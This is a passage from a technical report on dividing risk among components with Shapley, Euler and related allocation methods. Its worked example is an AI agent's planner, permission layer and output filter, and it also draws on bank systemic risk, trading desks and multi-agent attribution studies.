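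Samet and colleagues describe a transport problem that shows why the path matters. Two depots hold 20 loads each, and two destinations need 20 each. Sending a load from the cheap depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. From the expensive depot, the costs are 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies destination 2 from the cheap depot and destination 1 from the expensive one, for a total of 20,300. Billing by actual route would charge 20,000 to destination 1, although it costs less to serve than destination 2 from either depot. Charging every load at the cost of the last one delivered, which is 1,000 for destination 1 and 1,005 for destination 2, would collect 40,100, almost twice the total cost.

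If both destinations' orders grow together from 0 to 20 loads, the cheap depot can supply everything until each order reaches 10. The average marginal cost per load is therefore 505 for destination 1 and 510 for destination 2. Charging these amounts collects exactly 20,300, and destination 1 pays slightly less, as it should.

### The shares under a different reference state

All of the agent's shares so far assume perfect components as the reference state. If the filter's reference state is no filter at all, with $x_F = 10$, the planner's standalone risk rises from 10 to 210, and the coalition risk of the planner and the permission layer rises from 10 to 510. The total with every component in its real state is still 60. Averaging over the same six orders gives very different shares:

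| Reference state for the filter | Planner | Permission layer | Filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| No filter | 180 | 60 | −180 | 60 |

The filter's share is now a credit for preventing harm. It is smaller than the 450 incidents that the filter prevents today, because in half of the orders the filter is added before the planner, when there is nothing to stop. The planner's share is six times larger because it now includes harm that the filter stops. The permission layer's share is also six times larger, although its reference state is still perfection. A team's share can therefore change because the company chose a different comparison for another team.

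If the company uses absence as the reference state for both safeguards, the shares become 1,230 for the planner, −540 for the permission layer and −630 for the filter. This settles the earlier dispute over credit, because the shares no longer depend on which safeguard came first. But neither team can check its share against real events, because nobody has run the agent without its safeguards. The axioms apply only after someone has fixed the coalition risks, so two companies that fix them differently could both follow Shapley's method and report shares of +20 and −180 for identical filters.

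### Banks and trading desks

The most developed uses of the Shapley value for dividing risk are in finance. After the 2008 crisis, regulators wanted to know how much each bank contributed to the risk of the whole financial system. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) treated the system as a portfolio of banks, measured its risk by expected shortfall, and used each bank's Shapley share as a measure of its systemic importance.

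In simulations by Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, a bank's importance grew faster than its size. In a system of three large and 25 small banks, a large bank was about five times the size of a small one but had about 18 times the share of the risk. Large banks play a disproportionate part in the worst events. *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proves that, other things equal, a larger bank's importance rises more than in proportion to its size. Shared exposures also mattered in the simulations. When ten of 20 equal banks became more exposed to a common risk factor, their combined share of the risk rose from 44% to 60%, and the total risk also rose.

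They then applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. No single characteristic was a good guide to systemic importance. The largest institution contributed the most, but the fourth-largest contributor was one of the smallest institutions and among the least exposed to the common factor. It ranked so high because it was comparatively likely to default.

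An earlier draft, *Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009), distinguishes a bank's contribution to systemic risk from its participation in systemic events. Participation is the bank's expected loss when the whole system is in trouble, which is the share Euler allocation gives the bank when dividing expected shortfall. Contribution is the risk the bank adds to a group of banks, averaged over all groups. The draft recommends using participation to price insurance against systemic events and contribution for regulation.

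The draft also tries something close to a risk budget, fixing a target for systemic risk and setting capital requirements that make banks equally important relative to their size. If the banks differ only in their exposure to the common factor, this meets the target with less total capital than requirements that make every bank equally safe. The result suggests that holding every component to the same standard can be an inefficient way to keep within a total. But the model leaves out the chains of failure that lending between banks can cause, so it resembles the two deployments more than the agent.

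In *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, written at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, Scaringi and Bianchetti test allocation methods on the market-risk capital of a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of instruments. They divide the capital at three levels, among 4, 12 and 24 desks. At the top level, a simple proportional split would have given the largest share to the desk with the largest standalone risk. The Shapley value gave that desk a smaller share because its gains and losses tended to offset those of other important desks. Negative shares were more common at the lower levels, where each desk combines fewer positions.

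They propose two ways to remove negative shares for organisations that cannot use them. One sets the negative shares to zero and the other drops the minus sign. Both then rescale all the shares to fit the total. In the agent example with no filter as the reference state, setting the filter's share to zero gives 45 for the planner, 15 for the permission layer and 0 for the filter. Dropping the minus sign gives 25.7, 8.6 and 25.7, which charges the filter as much as the planner even though the filter's original share was a credit for preventing harm. Dropping the sign may matter little when the negative shares are tiny, as at the bank's top level, but it would be perverse for a safeguard.

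Scaringi and Bianchetti conclude that the Shapley value offers the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and the amount of computation required, even though they had to sample orders for the 24 desks. Their evidence against Euler allocation is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the main test, they measured risk by value-at-risk, for which they could only approximate the Euler shares, and they report that the approximations were not close. In their simpler tests with expected shortfall, the Euler shares converged to the correct values.

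## Estimating the shares of a real AI system

The coalition risks in the agent example came from a formula, but a company with a real agent has to estimate them. With three components, marginal contributions require four estimates, one for the system as it is and one for each version with a single component in its reference state. The Shapley value requires estimates for all eight coalitions.

### Where coalition risks come from

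The most direct method is to rerun the system on the same tasks with some components swapped for their reference states. This is easy when the reference state is the last approved version, since the company still has it. Removing a component can be harder. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed members from teams of language-model agents and noted that a team may not run at all without its orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others. Researchers who measure performance often score such a team zero, but on a measure of harm, a zero would make the broken system look perfectly safe.

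Testers can imitate a perfect component if they know the right answer to each test task. To imitate a perfect permission layer, for example, they can label the dangerous commands in advance and block every labelled command, whatever the real layer decides. Tests that remove safeguards need a sandbox because they would otherwise put customers' data at risk.

A second method is to simulate the surroundings as well as the system, using models of the users, the market or the network. The third is to have experts build a risk model, which may be the only choice for events that nobody can stage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing to state espionage. Each is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. A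 computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, calculates the resulting loss, and repeats this many times. Once such a model exists, calculating the risk of another coalition takes almost no effort, but the result can be no more accurate than the experts' estimates.

### The number of configurations

Each of $n$ components can be in its real state or its reference state, so there are $2^n$ configurations. That makes 8 for three components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

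The usual remedy is to draw orders of arrival at random and average what each component adds across them. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for teams of language-model agents. Fifty random orders require evaluating at most 452 configurations for ten components and at most 952 for twenty. The estimated shares still sum to the total because the components' additions sum to it in every order.

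Sampling random orders adds error even if the company knows every coalition risk exactly. The size of this error depends on how much a component's effect varies with its place in the order. The agent's permission layer adds 30 incidents in two of the six orders and none in the other four, so its effect has a standard deviation of about 14 incidents. A component like that in a larger system would have a sampling error of about 1.4 incidents after 100 random orders.

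In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of sampling on simulations small enough to compute the shares exactly, with four agents acting over five steps. They compared the sampled and exact shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are exactly proportional. It averaged between 0.66 and 0.98 with 10 samples and was above 0.99 with 1,000. The largest shares dominate this measure, so the estimate of a small share could still be quite inaccurate.

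### Rare harm

The number of configurations is the better-known obstacle, but the rarity of harm is usually the larger one. The permission layer's marginal contribution is the difference between today's 60 incidents per million tasks and the 30 that would remain with a perfect layer. If the company runs each configuration $N$ million times, the standard error of that difference, in incidents per million tasks, is

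$$\sqrt{\frac{60 + 30}{N}}.$$

| Runs of each configuration | Expected incidents, real layer | Expected incidents, perfect layer | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 | 3 | 30 ± 30 |
| 1 million | 60 | 30 | 30 ± 9.5 |
| 10 million | 600 | 300 | 30 ± 3 |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 3,000 | 30 ± 0.9 |

Reducing the error to 3, a tenth of the contribution, therefore takes about ten million runs of each configuration. At that rate, estimating the agent's Shapley shares would take 40 million runs, since four of the eight configurations have a perfect planner, cause no incidents and don't need to be run. The shares of 30, 10 and 20 would then each have an error of about 1. With ten components, running all 1,024 configurations ten million times each would take about ten billion runs, or about $100 million at one cent a run. Sampling orders reduces the number of configurations, but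 each still needs many runs because incidents are just as rare.

Testers can save runs by starting from incidents that have already happened. Ten million tasks with today's agent produce about 600 incidents. If testers replay each one with the permission layer's decision corrected, about 300 should disappear. The error falls from 3 to 1.7 because both versions of a task share the same random variation, and testers don't have to run a second configuration. An error of 3 would take only about 3.3 million tasks, which a busy deployment might handle in a few days. But this method misses any new incidents that the correction would cause, for example if the planner tried a worse command after the first was refused.

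Another way is importance sampling, which Tasche mentions for estimating rare bank losses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adapts it to language models by creating unsafe versions of a model, sampling their answers, and reweighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If testers altered the agent's planner to issue destructive commands in 30% of tasks instead of 0.3%, 100,000 tasks would produce about 300 commands that got past both safeguards, the same number as ten million ordinary tasks. The gain is smaller if a few answers carry most of the weight. The estimate will also be too low if the real planner makes kinds of mistakes that the altered one almost never makes.

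Every such figure depends on the tasks used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 language models consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The probabilities varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. According to the paper, OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts, also loses resolution when events are rare enough. A company that estimates shares from difficult test cases may get good information about those cases but the wrong shares for ordinary use.

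### Dividing modelled risk in logarithms

Among recent AI studies, the one by Murray and colleagues comes closest to dividing a risk budget, because they divide a change in risk, measured in dollars of expected yearly loss. This is the change in modelled risk when attackers use AI, compared with a baseline of little or no AI. The shares go to four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. These factors are features of the threat, not components that a team could own.

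The expected loss is the product of the four factors, and Murray and colleagues compute Shapley shares of its logarithm. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the damage per attack, so that the loss rises from 1 to 6. Without the logarithm, the doubling adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2. The tripling adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 3. The rise of 5 therefore splits 40/60. With the logarithm, the doubling adds $\log 2$ and the tripling adds $\log 3$ in either order, so the split is 39/61.

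The two methods nearly agree here, but they diverge when one factor grows much more than the other:

| Rise in loss | Made of | Split in logarithms | Split in plain units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | a doubling and a tripling | 39 / 61 | 40 / 60 |
| 100-fold | a doubling and a 50-fold rise | 15 / 85 | 26 / 74 |

Because order no longer matters, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own growth, so four factors require four ratios instead of 16 configurations. However, the shares describe a ratio rather than an amount. Shares of privacy losses and financial losses no longer add up to shares of the combined loss, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms.

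Logarithms also rule out a perfect reference state, since the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the agent's 60 incidents have no log-space shares against perfect components. Murray and colleagues mention a related difficulty with attacks that nobody attempts today, because the baseline number of attackers is zero. If the reference state is half of today's failure rates, the rise from 13.75 to 60 incidents splits 47/18/35 percent among the planner, permission layer and filter in logarithms, and 46/19/35 percent in plain units. The simple rule fails for the permission layer and the filter because the agent's total is a sum of products, so their shares again require averaging over orders.

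When some factors fall, Murray and colleagues divide each share by the sum of all the shares' absolute values. If one factor triples and another halves, the published figures would be 61% and −39%. These figures make scenarios easy to compare, but they don't sum to 100%, so they don't fully allocate the change.

The main driver varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. With the AI available in October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's.

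Those simulated experts are the main weakness. Nine human specialists estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, and a language model playing five experts supplied the estimates for the rest. Where both covered the same scenario, the humans estimated a much larger rise in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The shares are probably most useful for showing where experts disagree.

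### Simulated disasters and very large populations

Tang and colleagues also divided risk, but in simulations. Their language-model agents worked and consumed in an economy, traded in a financial market, or reacted to posts on a social network. They measured risk as the variance of forecast errors for inflation or market returns, or of opinions on the network. They treated each action by each agent as a separate player. The reference state was a safe action chosen by experts, so the method resembles the comparison with perfect components. After each substitution, the simulation continued from the changed action.

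The simulations had 10 or 20 agents, with five runs for each combination of scenario and model. In most cases, a minority of agents accounted for much of the risk. To test the shares, Tang and colleagues replaced the ten actions with the largest shares. This cut the risk by 60% in the financial market when GPT-4o mini played the agents. In the economy, with Qwen-Plus, it cut the risk by only 1%, and replacing only the top three actions raised it by 32%. Their method still beat four alternatives in most settings. Such failures can happen because a Shapley share averages an action's effect over many combinations of actions, while the test tries only one.

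The study included only runs in which an extreme event had occurred. This avoids the problem of rare harm, because nobody has to wait for a disaster, but the shares can only explain disasters that happened. They can't be used to estimate how often to expect one, which a risk budget also requires.

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Aumann-Shapley value to a far larger group, 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. The total it divides is an indicator of public activity, such as how much attention a topic received, rather than risk or performance. This indicator is computed from each user's followers, posts and replies. The calculation took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes for a Shapley estimate from 1,000 sampled orders.

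That speed comes from having an explicit formula for the total, so no one has to rerun anything. The agent's shares would be just as quick to compute from its formula, and the only difficult part would be estimating the 10, 20 and 30. A company can't use this method if it doesn't know how its components' failures combine.

The Bluesky study also shows how pilot tests can mislead. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers received 24% of the total, but 48% in samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users. The paper proves that a single correction factor is guaranteed to reconcile a sample with the whole population only if the indicator is an average of separate contributions from each user. A risk measure that counts joint failures doesn't meet that condition, so a company can't safely test a handful of its agents and scale up their shares.

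### Reruns and the actual run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to reruns altogether. If testers remove one agent's message, the agents after it see a different conversation and write different replies. The comparison then describes a different run and may not explain the original. Reruns are also expensive, and their results vary with chance and with small changes in the prompts.

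Their alternative uses a single recorded run. A language model lists the pieces of content that earned points and traces each back through the agents that supplied or transformed it. The method then divides credit for the quality score, rather than risk, among the agents whose work was necessary, much as each incident in the agent's log was split among the components that had failed.

On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, the new method's ranking of the agents had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ranking by exact Shapley values from reruns (1 means identical order). The ranking from removing one agent at a time had a correlation of 0.58. The new method needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. But Jiang and colleagues had the agents work independently, in which case the two approaches should agree in theory. They don't claim that a run has only one correct map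 of its content.

They found that the method sometimes got the sign wrong on items that deducted points for bad content. This matters for dividing harm, because a harm score would consist entirely of such items. They also found that in more complex teams, some agents contributed little content but could still bring down the whole system when corrupted. A permission layer might likewise look unimportant because it writes almost nothing.

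The objection is strong when a company wants to explain a particular incident, but weaker when it sets a budget, because a budget concerns future runs. For a budget, the company wants to know how much harm a better filter would prevent on average, including the effects of any changes in what the other components do next. It can measure this with enough reruns.

Yang and colleagues use different methods for credit and blame. When a team of agents succeeds, they divide its performance score by the Shapley value. To save work, they replay the recorded run up to the first turn of a removed agent. When the team fails, its score is zero and there is nothing to divide, so they look for the first message that took the run off track. They judge later messages separately so that agents who tried to repair the damage don't share the blame. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

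A company that counts harm avoids the zero-score problem, because every incident counts as one. Looking for a first error would also bring back the dispute between the agent's teams. If a run is off track as soon as the planner issues a destructive command, the planner gets the blame for all 30 such incidents. If it is off track only when nothing can stop the command, the last safeguard to fail gets the blame.

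### Checks on the estimates

The first step is to put error bars on the shares. If the company had run each of the agent's configurations only 100,000 times, each Shapley share would have an error of about 10, which is as large as the permission layer's whole share. The error bars should account for chance in the runs, the sampling of orders and the choice of test tasks. A simple way to see the effect of the tasks is to recompute the shares several hundred times, each time with tasks redrawn at random from the test set, with repeats allowed.

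The next check is to change the reference state. Lu and colleagues did this when dividing success rates among the members of four- to six-agent teams working on planning, office work, web research and programming. In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated the shares on members the team could not work without. Replacing an agent's model with a weaker one spread the shares more evenly. In the Bluesky study, changing the starting point from zero to the population average left the ranking of users almost unchanged, but starting from the first day's data reduced the rank correlation to 0.08. If the shares move that much, the company has to decide which comparison it wants to make before using any of them.

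Asking a language model to imagine the system without a component is not an adequate substitute for running the test. When Lu and colleagues tried this on a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases. Most errors were predictions that a team would succeed without one of its members when it actually failed. The same kind of error about a missing safeguard would understate the harm that the safeguard prevents.

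A third check compares the rankings from different methods. Lu and colleagues compared Shapley values with the simpler method of changing one agent at a time, which used between a half and a twelfth as many tokens, and found average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.10–0.50 on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role, because removing either one made little difference when the other could do its work. Safety engineers deliberately duplicate safeguards, so the one-at-a-time method is least reliable for the components they most need to understand. Agreement on rank also isn't enough for a budget, whose shares must sum to the total. The agent's marginal contributions rank its components in the same order as the Shapley shares do, but they sum to more than twice the total.

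A component's share of a system's performance can't be used as its share of the harm. Lu and colleagues ranked the agents in a medical team by their effect on diagnostic accuracy and by their effect on ethical reasoning, and found that one ranking was almost the reverse of the other. Giving three of the agents a different model raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

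## Choosing a method: which properties can be had together

Once a company has estimated its coalition risks, it can apply any of the methods, but different methods will give different shares. It could choose a method by listing the properties it wants the shares to have. But some combinations of reasonable properties are impossible, and which combinations are possible depends on whether the system is like the deployments or like the agent.

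### The core

An allocation is in the core if the shares sum to the total and no group of components pays more than its own coalition risk:

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = R(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le R(S)\ \text{ for every group } S.$$

In the deployment example, A's share can be at most 3 and B's at most 4, and the two must add up to 5. A's share can therefore be anything from 1 to 3. The Euler, Shapley, SCRB and rescaled marginal shares all meet these limits.

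The test is harder to pass with three components because it also applies to pairs. In the earlier case where a third deployment, C, ran on the same model as B, dividing the total of 7.29 in proportion to standalone risk would assign A and B 5.11 together, more than their coalition risk of 5. A and C would be assigned 4.38, which exceeds their coalition risk of 4.24. Both pairs contain A, and the proportional method does not account for A's independence. The Euler shares pass the test for every group.

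Game theorists usually explain the core by the threat of leaving, because a group allocated more than its standalone risk would do better alone. This threat means little inside a company, where teams can't leave. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, acknowledge the objection and give a second reading. In a core allocation, everyone outside a group is together allocated no more than their risk as a coalition, so the group must bear at least the risk it adds to theirs and can't shift any of it onto them.

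The core can be empty if the company chooses its risk measure badly. In an earlier table, each deployment alone had almost no chance of losing more than $35 million, but the company had a 2.3% chance. No division of that 2.3% can keep both deployments within their standalone figures. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) calls full allocation and this kind of limit "somehow incompatible" for measures that are not coherent.

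A risk measure is coherent if it is subadditive and homogeneous of degree 1 and meets two further conditions. A business that never does worse than another must have no more risk than the other, and adding a guaranteed loss of $1 million to a business must raise its risk by exactly $1 million. Expected shortfall is coherent. Standard deviation is not, because it also counts unusually good years as risk. Csóka, Herings and Kóczy proved that the core is never empty under a coherent measure.

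### Why the core conflicts with strong monotonicity

Csóka and Pintér prove that, under coherent risk measures, no method always satisfies both the core and strong monotonicity, which keeps a component's share from rising when it adds no more risk to any coalition than before. The proof has three steps:

1. Young had shown that only the Shapley value combines full allocation, equal treatment and strong monotonicity. Csóka and Pintér show that this remains true if a method only has to cover companies with coherent risk measures.
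2. The Shapley value is sometimes outside the core. No method can therefore combine the core with both equal treatment and strong monotonicity.
3. Giving up equal treatment does not help. If a method satisfied the other two conditions but favoured some divisions, a company could apply it under every possible relabelling of the divisions and average the results. The averages would still satisfy both conditions and would also treat equals equally, which step 2 rules out.

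Their example for step 2 has three divisions. With a fixed loss added to each division to make the figures positive, each has a risk of 1 alone. Division 2 hedges both of the others, so its combined risk with either is only 1. Divisions 1 and 3 have a combined risk of 2, and so do all three together. The Shapley shares are 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6, so divisions 1 and 2 are together allocated 7/6, more than their combined risk of 1. The only allocation in the core assigns 0 to division 2 and 1 to each of the others.

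Another of their examples shows that every method that stays in the core can reward a division for doing worse, or for reporting that it did. Five divisions face 19 scenarios, and the company judges its risk by the worst one. In that scenario the divisions earn 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3, and these amounts are the only credits in the core. Suppose division 2 then earns 3 less in a different scenario, where the divisions had earned 0, 4, 2, 7 and 1. This becomes the worst scenario, and the only credits in the core are now 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1. The company's worst result has fallen from 12 to 11, but any method that stays in the core must raise division 2's credit from 0 to 1.

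Coalitional monotonicity, a weaker monotonicity condition, requires that no member of a group lose when that group's result improves and all other groups' results stay the same. Housman and Clark (1998) proved in *Core and monotonic allocation methods* that no core method satisfies this condition with four or more participants, although infinitely many do with three.

The conflict does not arise if each component adds less risk the more components are already present, because the Shapley shares are then always in the core. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, explains the equivalent result for shared gains. Independent deployments always meet this condition if the company measures risk by standard deviation. Deployments that share a model can violate it. For example, deployment C adds 1.24 to the risk of A alone but 2.29 to the risk of A and B together, because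 B and C have the same weakness.

### How often the methods leave the core

*Properties of risk capital allocation methods* (Balog, Bátyi and colleagues, 2014) tests how much the conflict matters in practice. It begins with three units and four equally likely scenarios, and measures risk by the loss in the worst one.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in scenario 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
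| Loss in scenario 2 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 107 |
| Loss in scenario 3 | 6 | 0 | 99 | 105 |
| Loss in scenario 4 | 0 | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| Standalone risk | 10 | 10 | 100 | 107 (all three together) |

Units 1 and 2 have a combined risk of 20, and each has a combined risk of 105 with unit 3. The methods divide the total of 107 as follows:

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
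| Proportional to standalone risk | 8.92 | 8.92 | 89.17 | Yes |
| Rescaled marginal contributions | 2.35 | 2.35 | 102.30 | No |
| Beta | −8.74 | −8.30 | 124.04 | No |
| Cost gap | 6.41 | 6.41 | 94.17 | Yes |
| Euler | 3 | 4 | 100 | Yes |
| Shapley | 6.5 | 6.5 | 94 | Yes |
| Nucleolus | 6 | 6 | 95 | Yes |

Three of these methods have not appeared earlier in this report. The beta method divides the total in proportion to each unit's covariance with the whole. These are the proportions used for standard deviation, applied to a different risk measure. The cost gap method resembles SCRB, but it also considers groups when dividing the part that marginal contributions leave over. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A group's saving is its coalition risk minus the total risk allocated to its members.

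Rescaled marginal contributions assign unit 3 more than its standalone risk of 100. The Euler shares are in the core but violate equal treatment. Units 1 and 2 add the same risk to every coalition, yet they get shares of 3 and 4 because those are their losses in the company's worst scenario. This is unfair only if coalition risks contain everything relevant to a fair share. A company that wants to know how much each unit loses in the worst scenario has a good reason to distinguish the two.

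Balog and colleagues then generated 100,000 random companies for each setting, with three or four units and $100 million invested in each unit. Each unit's returns had a standard deviation between 1% and 4%, and the correlations were random. They calculated each coalition's expected shortfall in the worst 1% of cases from 1,000 simulated returns, about four years of trading days. Some runs used normally distributed returns, and others used a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are more common. The table shows the percentage of companies in which each method's shares were in the core.

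| Method | 3 units, normal | 4 units, normal | 3 units, heavy tails | 4 units, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled marginal contributions | 20.3 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 6.1 |
| Proportional to standalone risk | 26.2 | 10.2 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| Shapley | 59.3 | 39.6 | 57.1 | 39.1 |
| Beta | 80.8 | 73.5 | 57.8 | 47.5 |
| Cost gap | 99.8 | 97.6 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| Euler | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The nucleolus is always in the core when the core is not empty, so it did not need testing. Rates fell for every other method except Euler when the number of units rose from three to four. *Properties and comparison of risk capital allocation methods* (Balog, Csóka and colleagues, 2017) extended the simulations to up to nine units and compared the seven methods on ten properties.

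These rates probably don't carry over directly to AI deployments. The random correlations were as likely to be negative as positive, whereas deployments that share a model will mostly have bad years together. The rates also count even a small violation of the core conditions as a failure, so they don't show how far outside the core the Shapley shares were.

Euler allocation satisfies all the properties only when the total risk has a definite slope. In the earlier example with two equally bad scenarios, growing deployment A raised the total at a rate of 8, and growing deployment B raised it at a rate of 7. If the company used these rates as shares, they would add up to 15, although the total risk was 10. Such ties almost never occur in random simulations, but they can when a company works from a short list of imagined disasters.

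Employees may also care less about the core than theorists do. *Capital Allocation in the Insurance Sector* (Balog, 2017) cites an experiment by Homburg and Scherpereel with real economic actors. Participants judged fairness more by whether the method was transparent and simple, and whether any unit was allocated more than its standalone risk, than by whether the allocation was in the core.

### The reverse condition for conjunctive harm

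None of these results about the core applies to the agent. Its standalone risks are 10 for the planner and 0 for each safeguard, so shares in the core could sum to at most 10. The total is 60, so the core is empty and no method can satisfy the core condition.

The usable condition is the reverse, that each group bears at least the harm it would cause alone. If the shares sum to the total, this also means that no group bears more than the harm that would disappear if all its members were perfect:

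$$R(S) \le \sum_{i \in S} x_i \le R(N) - R(N \setminus S).$$

Courts face the same problem when several people jointly cause an injury. Dehez and Ferey (2012), in *How to share joint liability*, propose these two limits for dividing the damages. They call the lower limit a group's potential damage and the upper limit its additional damage. For the agent, the limits are:

| Group | Least it can bear | Most it can bear |
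|---|---|---|
| Planner | 10 | 60 |
| Permission layer | 0 | 30 |
| Filter | 0 | 50 |
| Planner and permission layer | 10 | 60 |
| Planner and filter | 30 | 60 |
| Permission layer and filter | 0 | 50 |

The Shapley shares of 30, 10 and 20 meet every limit. Dehez explains that if all the interaction terms are zero or positive, as the agent's 10, 20 and 30 are, an allocation meets the reverse condition exactly when it divides each term, in any proportions, among that term's own components. The Shapley value divides each term equally, so it always meets the condition. In such systems, one method can therefore give a company full allocation, equal treatment, strong monotonicity and a fair limit on every group.

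The condition is weak. It prevents the company from charging the permission layer for incidents in which that layer played no part, but it allows both the planner team's preferred split (10, 15 and 35) and the filter team's (60, 0 and 0). The company can still use it to expose the assumptions behind a negotiated split, because Dehez and Ferey show that any split within the limits implies a set of weights for the parties. For example, an equal split of 20 incidents each implies weights of 1 for the planner, 6 for the permission layer and 2 for the filter. In the incidents where all three failed, the company would be holding the permission layer six times as responsible as the planner.

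The nucleolus has no advantage here. Applied to the reverse condition, it gives the planner 27.5, the permission layer 15 and the filter 17.5. If the other two teams then eliminated all 30 incidents that did not involve the permission layer, the permission layer's share would fall from 15 to 10, even though it would add exactly as much risk to every coalition as before. Under the Shapley value, its share would be 10 both before and after the change.

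The interaction terms are positive whenever the reference states are perfect and a perfect version of any one of the failed components would have prevented the incident, whether or not the failures are correlated. But if two tools each leak the same customer record, fixing only one prevents nothing. Each tool alone causes one incident and both together also cause one, so the reverse condition would require the shares to add up to two incidents when there is only one.

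Changing the reference state can also make the condition impossible to meet. If the filter's reference state is no filter at all, the planner and the permission layer have a coalition risk of 510 and the filter alone has a risk of 0. The reverse condition would require shares totalling at least 510 in a system with 60 incidents. The ordinary core is empty too, because the permission layer could bear at most 0 and the planner and filter together at most 30, which is less than the 60 incidents to be allocated.

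### Shares that stay put when another component shrinks

A team might also want its share to depend only on its own behaviour. *An impossibility theorem on capital allocation* (Guan, Tsanakas and Wang, 2023) studies a weaker version of this property called shrinking independence, which requires that the other businesses' shares stay the same when one business reduces its exposure proportionally.

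The deployment example violates it. Suppose deployment A halves in size, so that its standard deviation falls from 3 to 1.5. The total risk falls from 5 to $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.27$. B's Euler share rises from 3.2 to $16/4.27 \approx 3.75$, although B has changed nothing. A's losses used to offset some of B's, and a smaller A offsets less. B's share rises under the other methods as well:

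| Method | B's share before | B's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to standalone risk | 2.86 | 3.11 |
| Shapley and SCRB | 3.00 | 3.39 |
| Euler | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Rescaled marginal contributions | 3.33 | 3.89 |

Guan and colleagues prove that switching methods cannot solve the problem. They require shrinking independence, shares that approach zero as all the losses do, and a total that depends only on the company's combined loss. The only allocation that meets all three sets each business's share to its average loss. Few companies would accept this, because an average loss doesn't measure how much a business could lose in a bad year.

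If B shrinks almost to nothing, A's share stays the same by shrinking independence. But A is now almost the whole company, so its share must be its standalone risk of 3. Shrinking A instead shows that B's share must be 4. The shares would then sum to 7, but the total is 5. To avoid this contradiction, the risk measure must be one for which standalone risks always sum to the total, and the average is the only such measure that depends just on how likely each loss is.

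A weaker condition requires only that B's share not rise when A shrinks. Guan and colleagues show that it leads to the same result if combining losses never increases risk and a business's share falls to zero as the business shrinks to zero. The result holds even if the company applies the condition only to businesses whose losses are strongly, but not perfectly, correlated, so the loss of a hedge can't fully explain it.

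The agent does at least meet the weaker condition, because an improvement by one team lowers the others' shares. If the planner team halves its failure rate, the permission layer's Shapley share falls from 10 to 5 and the filter's from 20 to 10. The agent still can't meet the full condition, under which a component's share could not change as the others got worse. With the other components perfect, the planner's share would be 10 and each safeguard's would be 0. If the shares had to stay at those values, 50 incidents would not be assigned to any component.

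A company can have shrinking independence if it lets the shares add up to more or less than its measured risk. Guan and colleagues describe a method called stress allocation, which averages each business's loss, giving more weight to scenarios in which individual businesses do badly. It ranks each business's losses only against that business's own other losses, so halving A does not change the weights or B's share.

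Under such a rule, the shares can stop summing to the total risk when a deployment changes. Suppose the losses are normally distributed, the company measures them from their averages, and it calibrates one such rule so that the shares sum to 5 today. A's share is then about 2.14 and B's about 2.86. After A halves, its share is 1.07 and B's is still 2.86. These sum to 3.93, but the actual risk is 4.27, so the company would have to carry the missing 0.34 centrally. Guan and colleagues see this as a choice between central control and autonomy for each business. They report that insurance practitioners are often reluctant to use Euler allocation because shares move for reasons outside a manager's control.

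### The methods compared

In the table, "yes" means a method always has the property, and "no" means the method can lack it. The columns for diversifying systems apply when losses add across components and the risk measure is smooth, subadditive and homogeneous of degree 1. The columns for conjunctive systems apply when the reference states are perfect and any one of the failed components could have prevented the incident.

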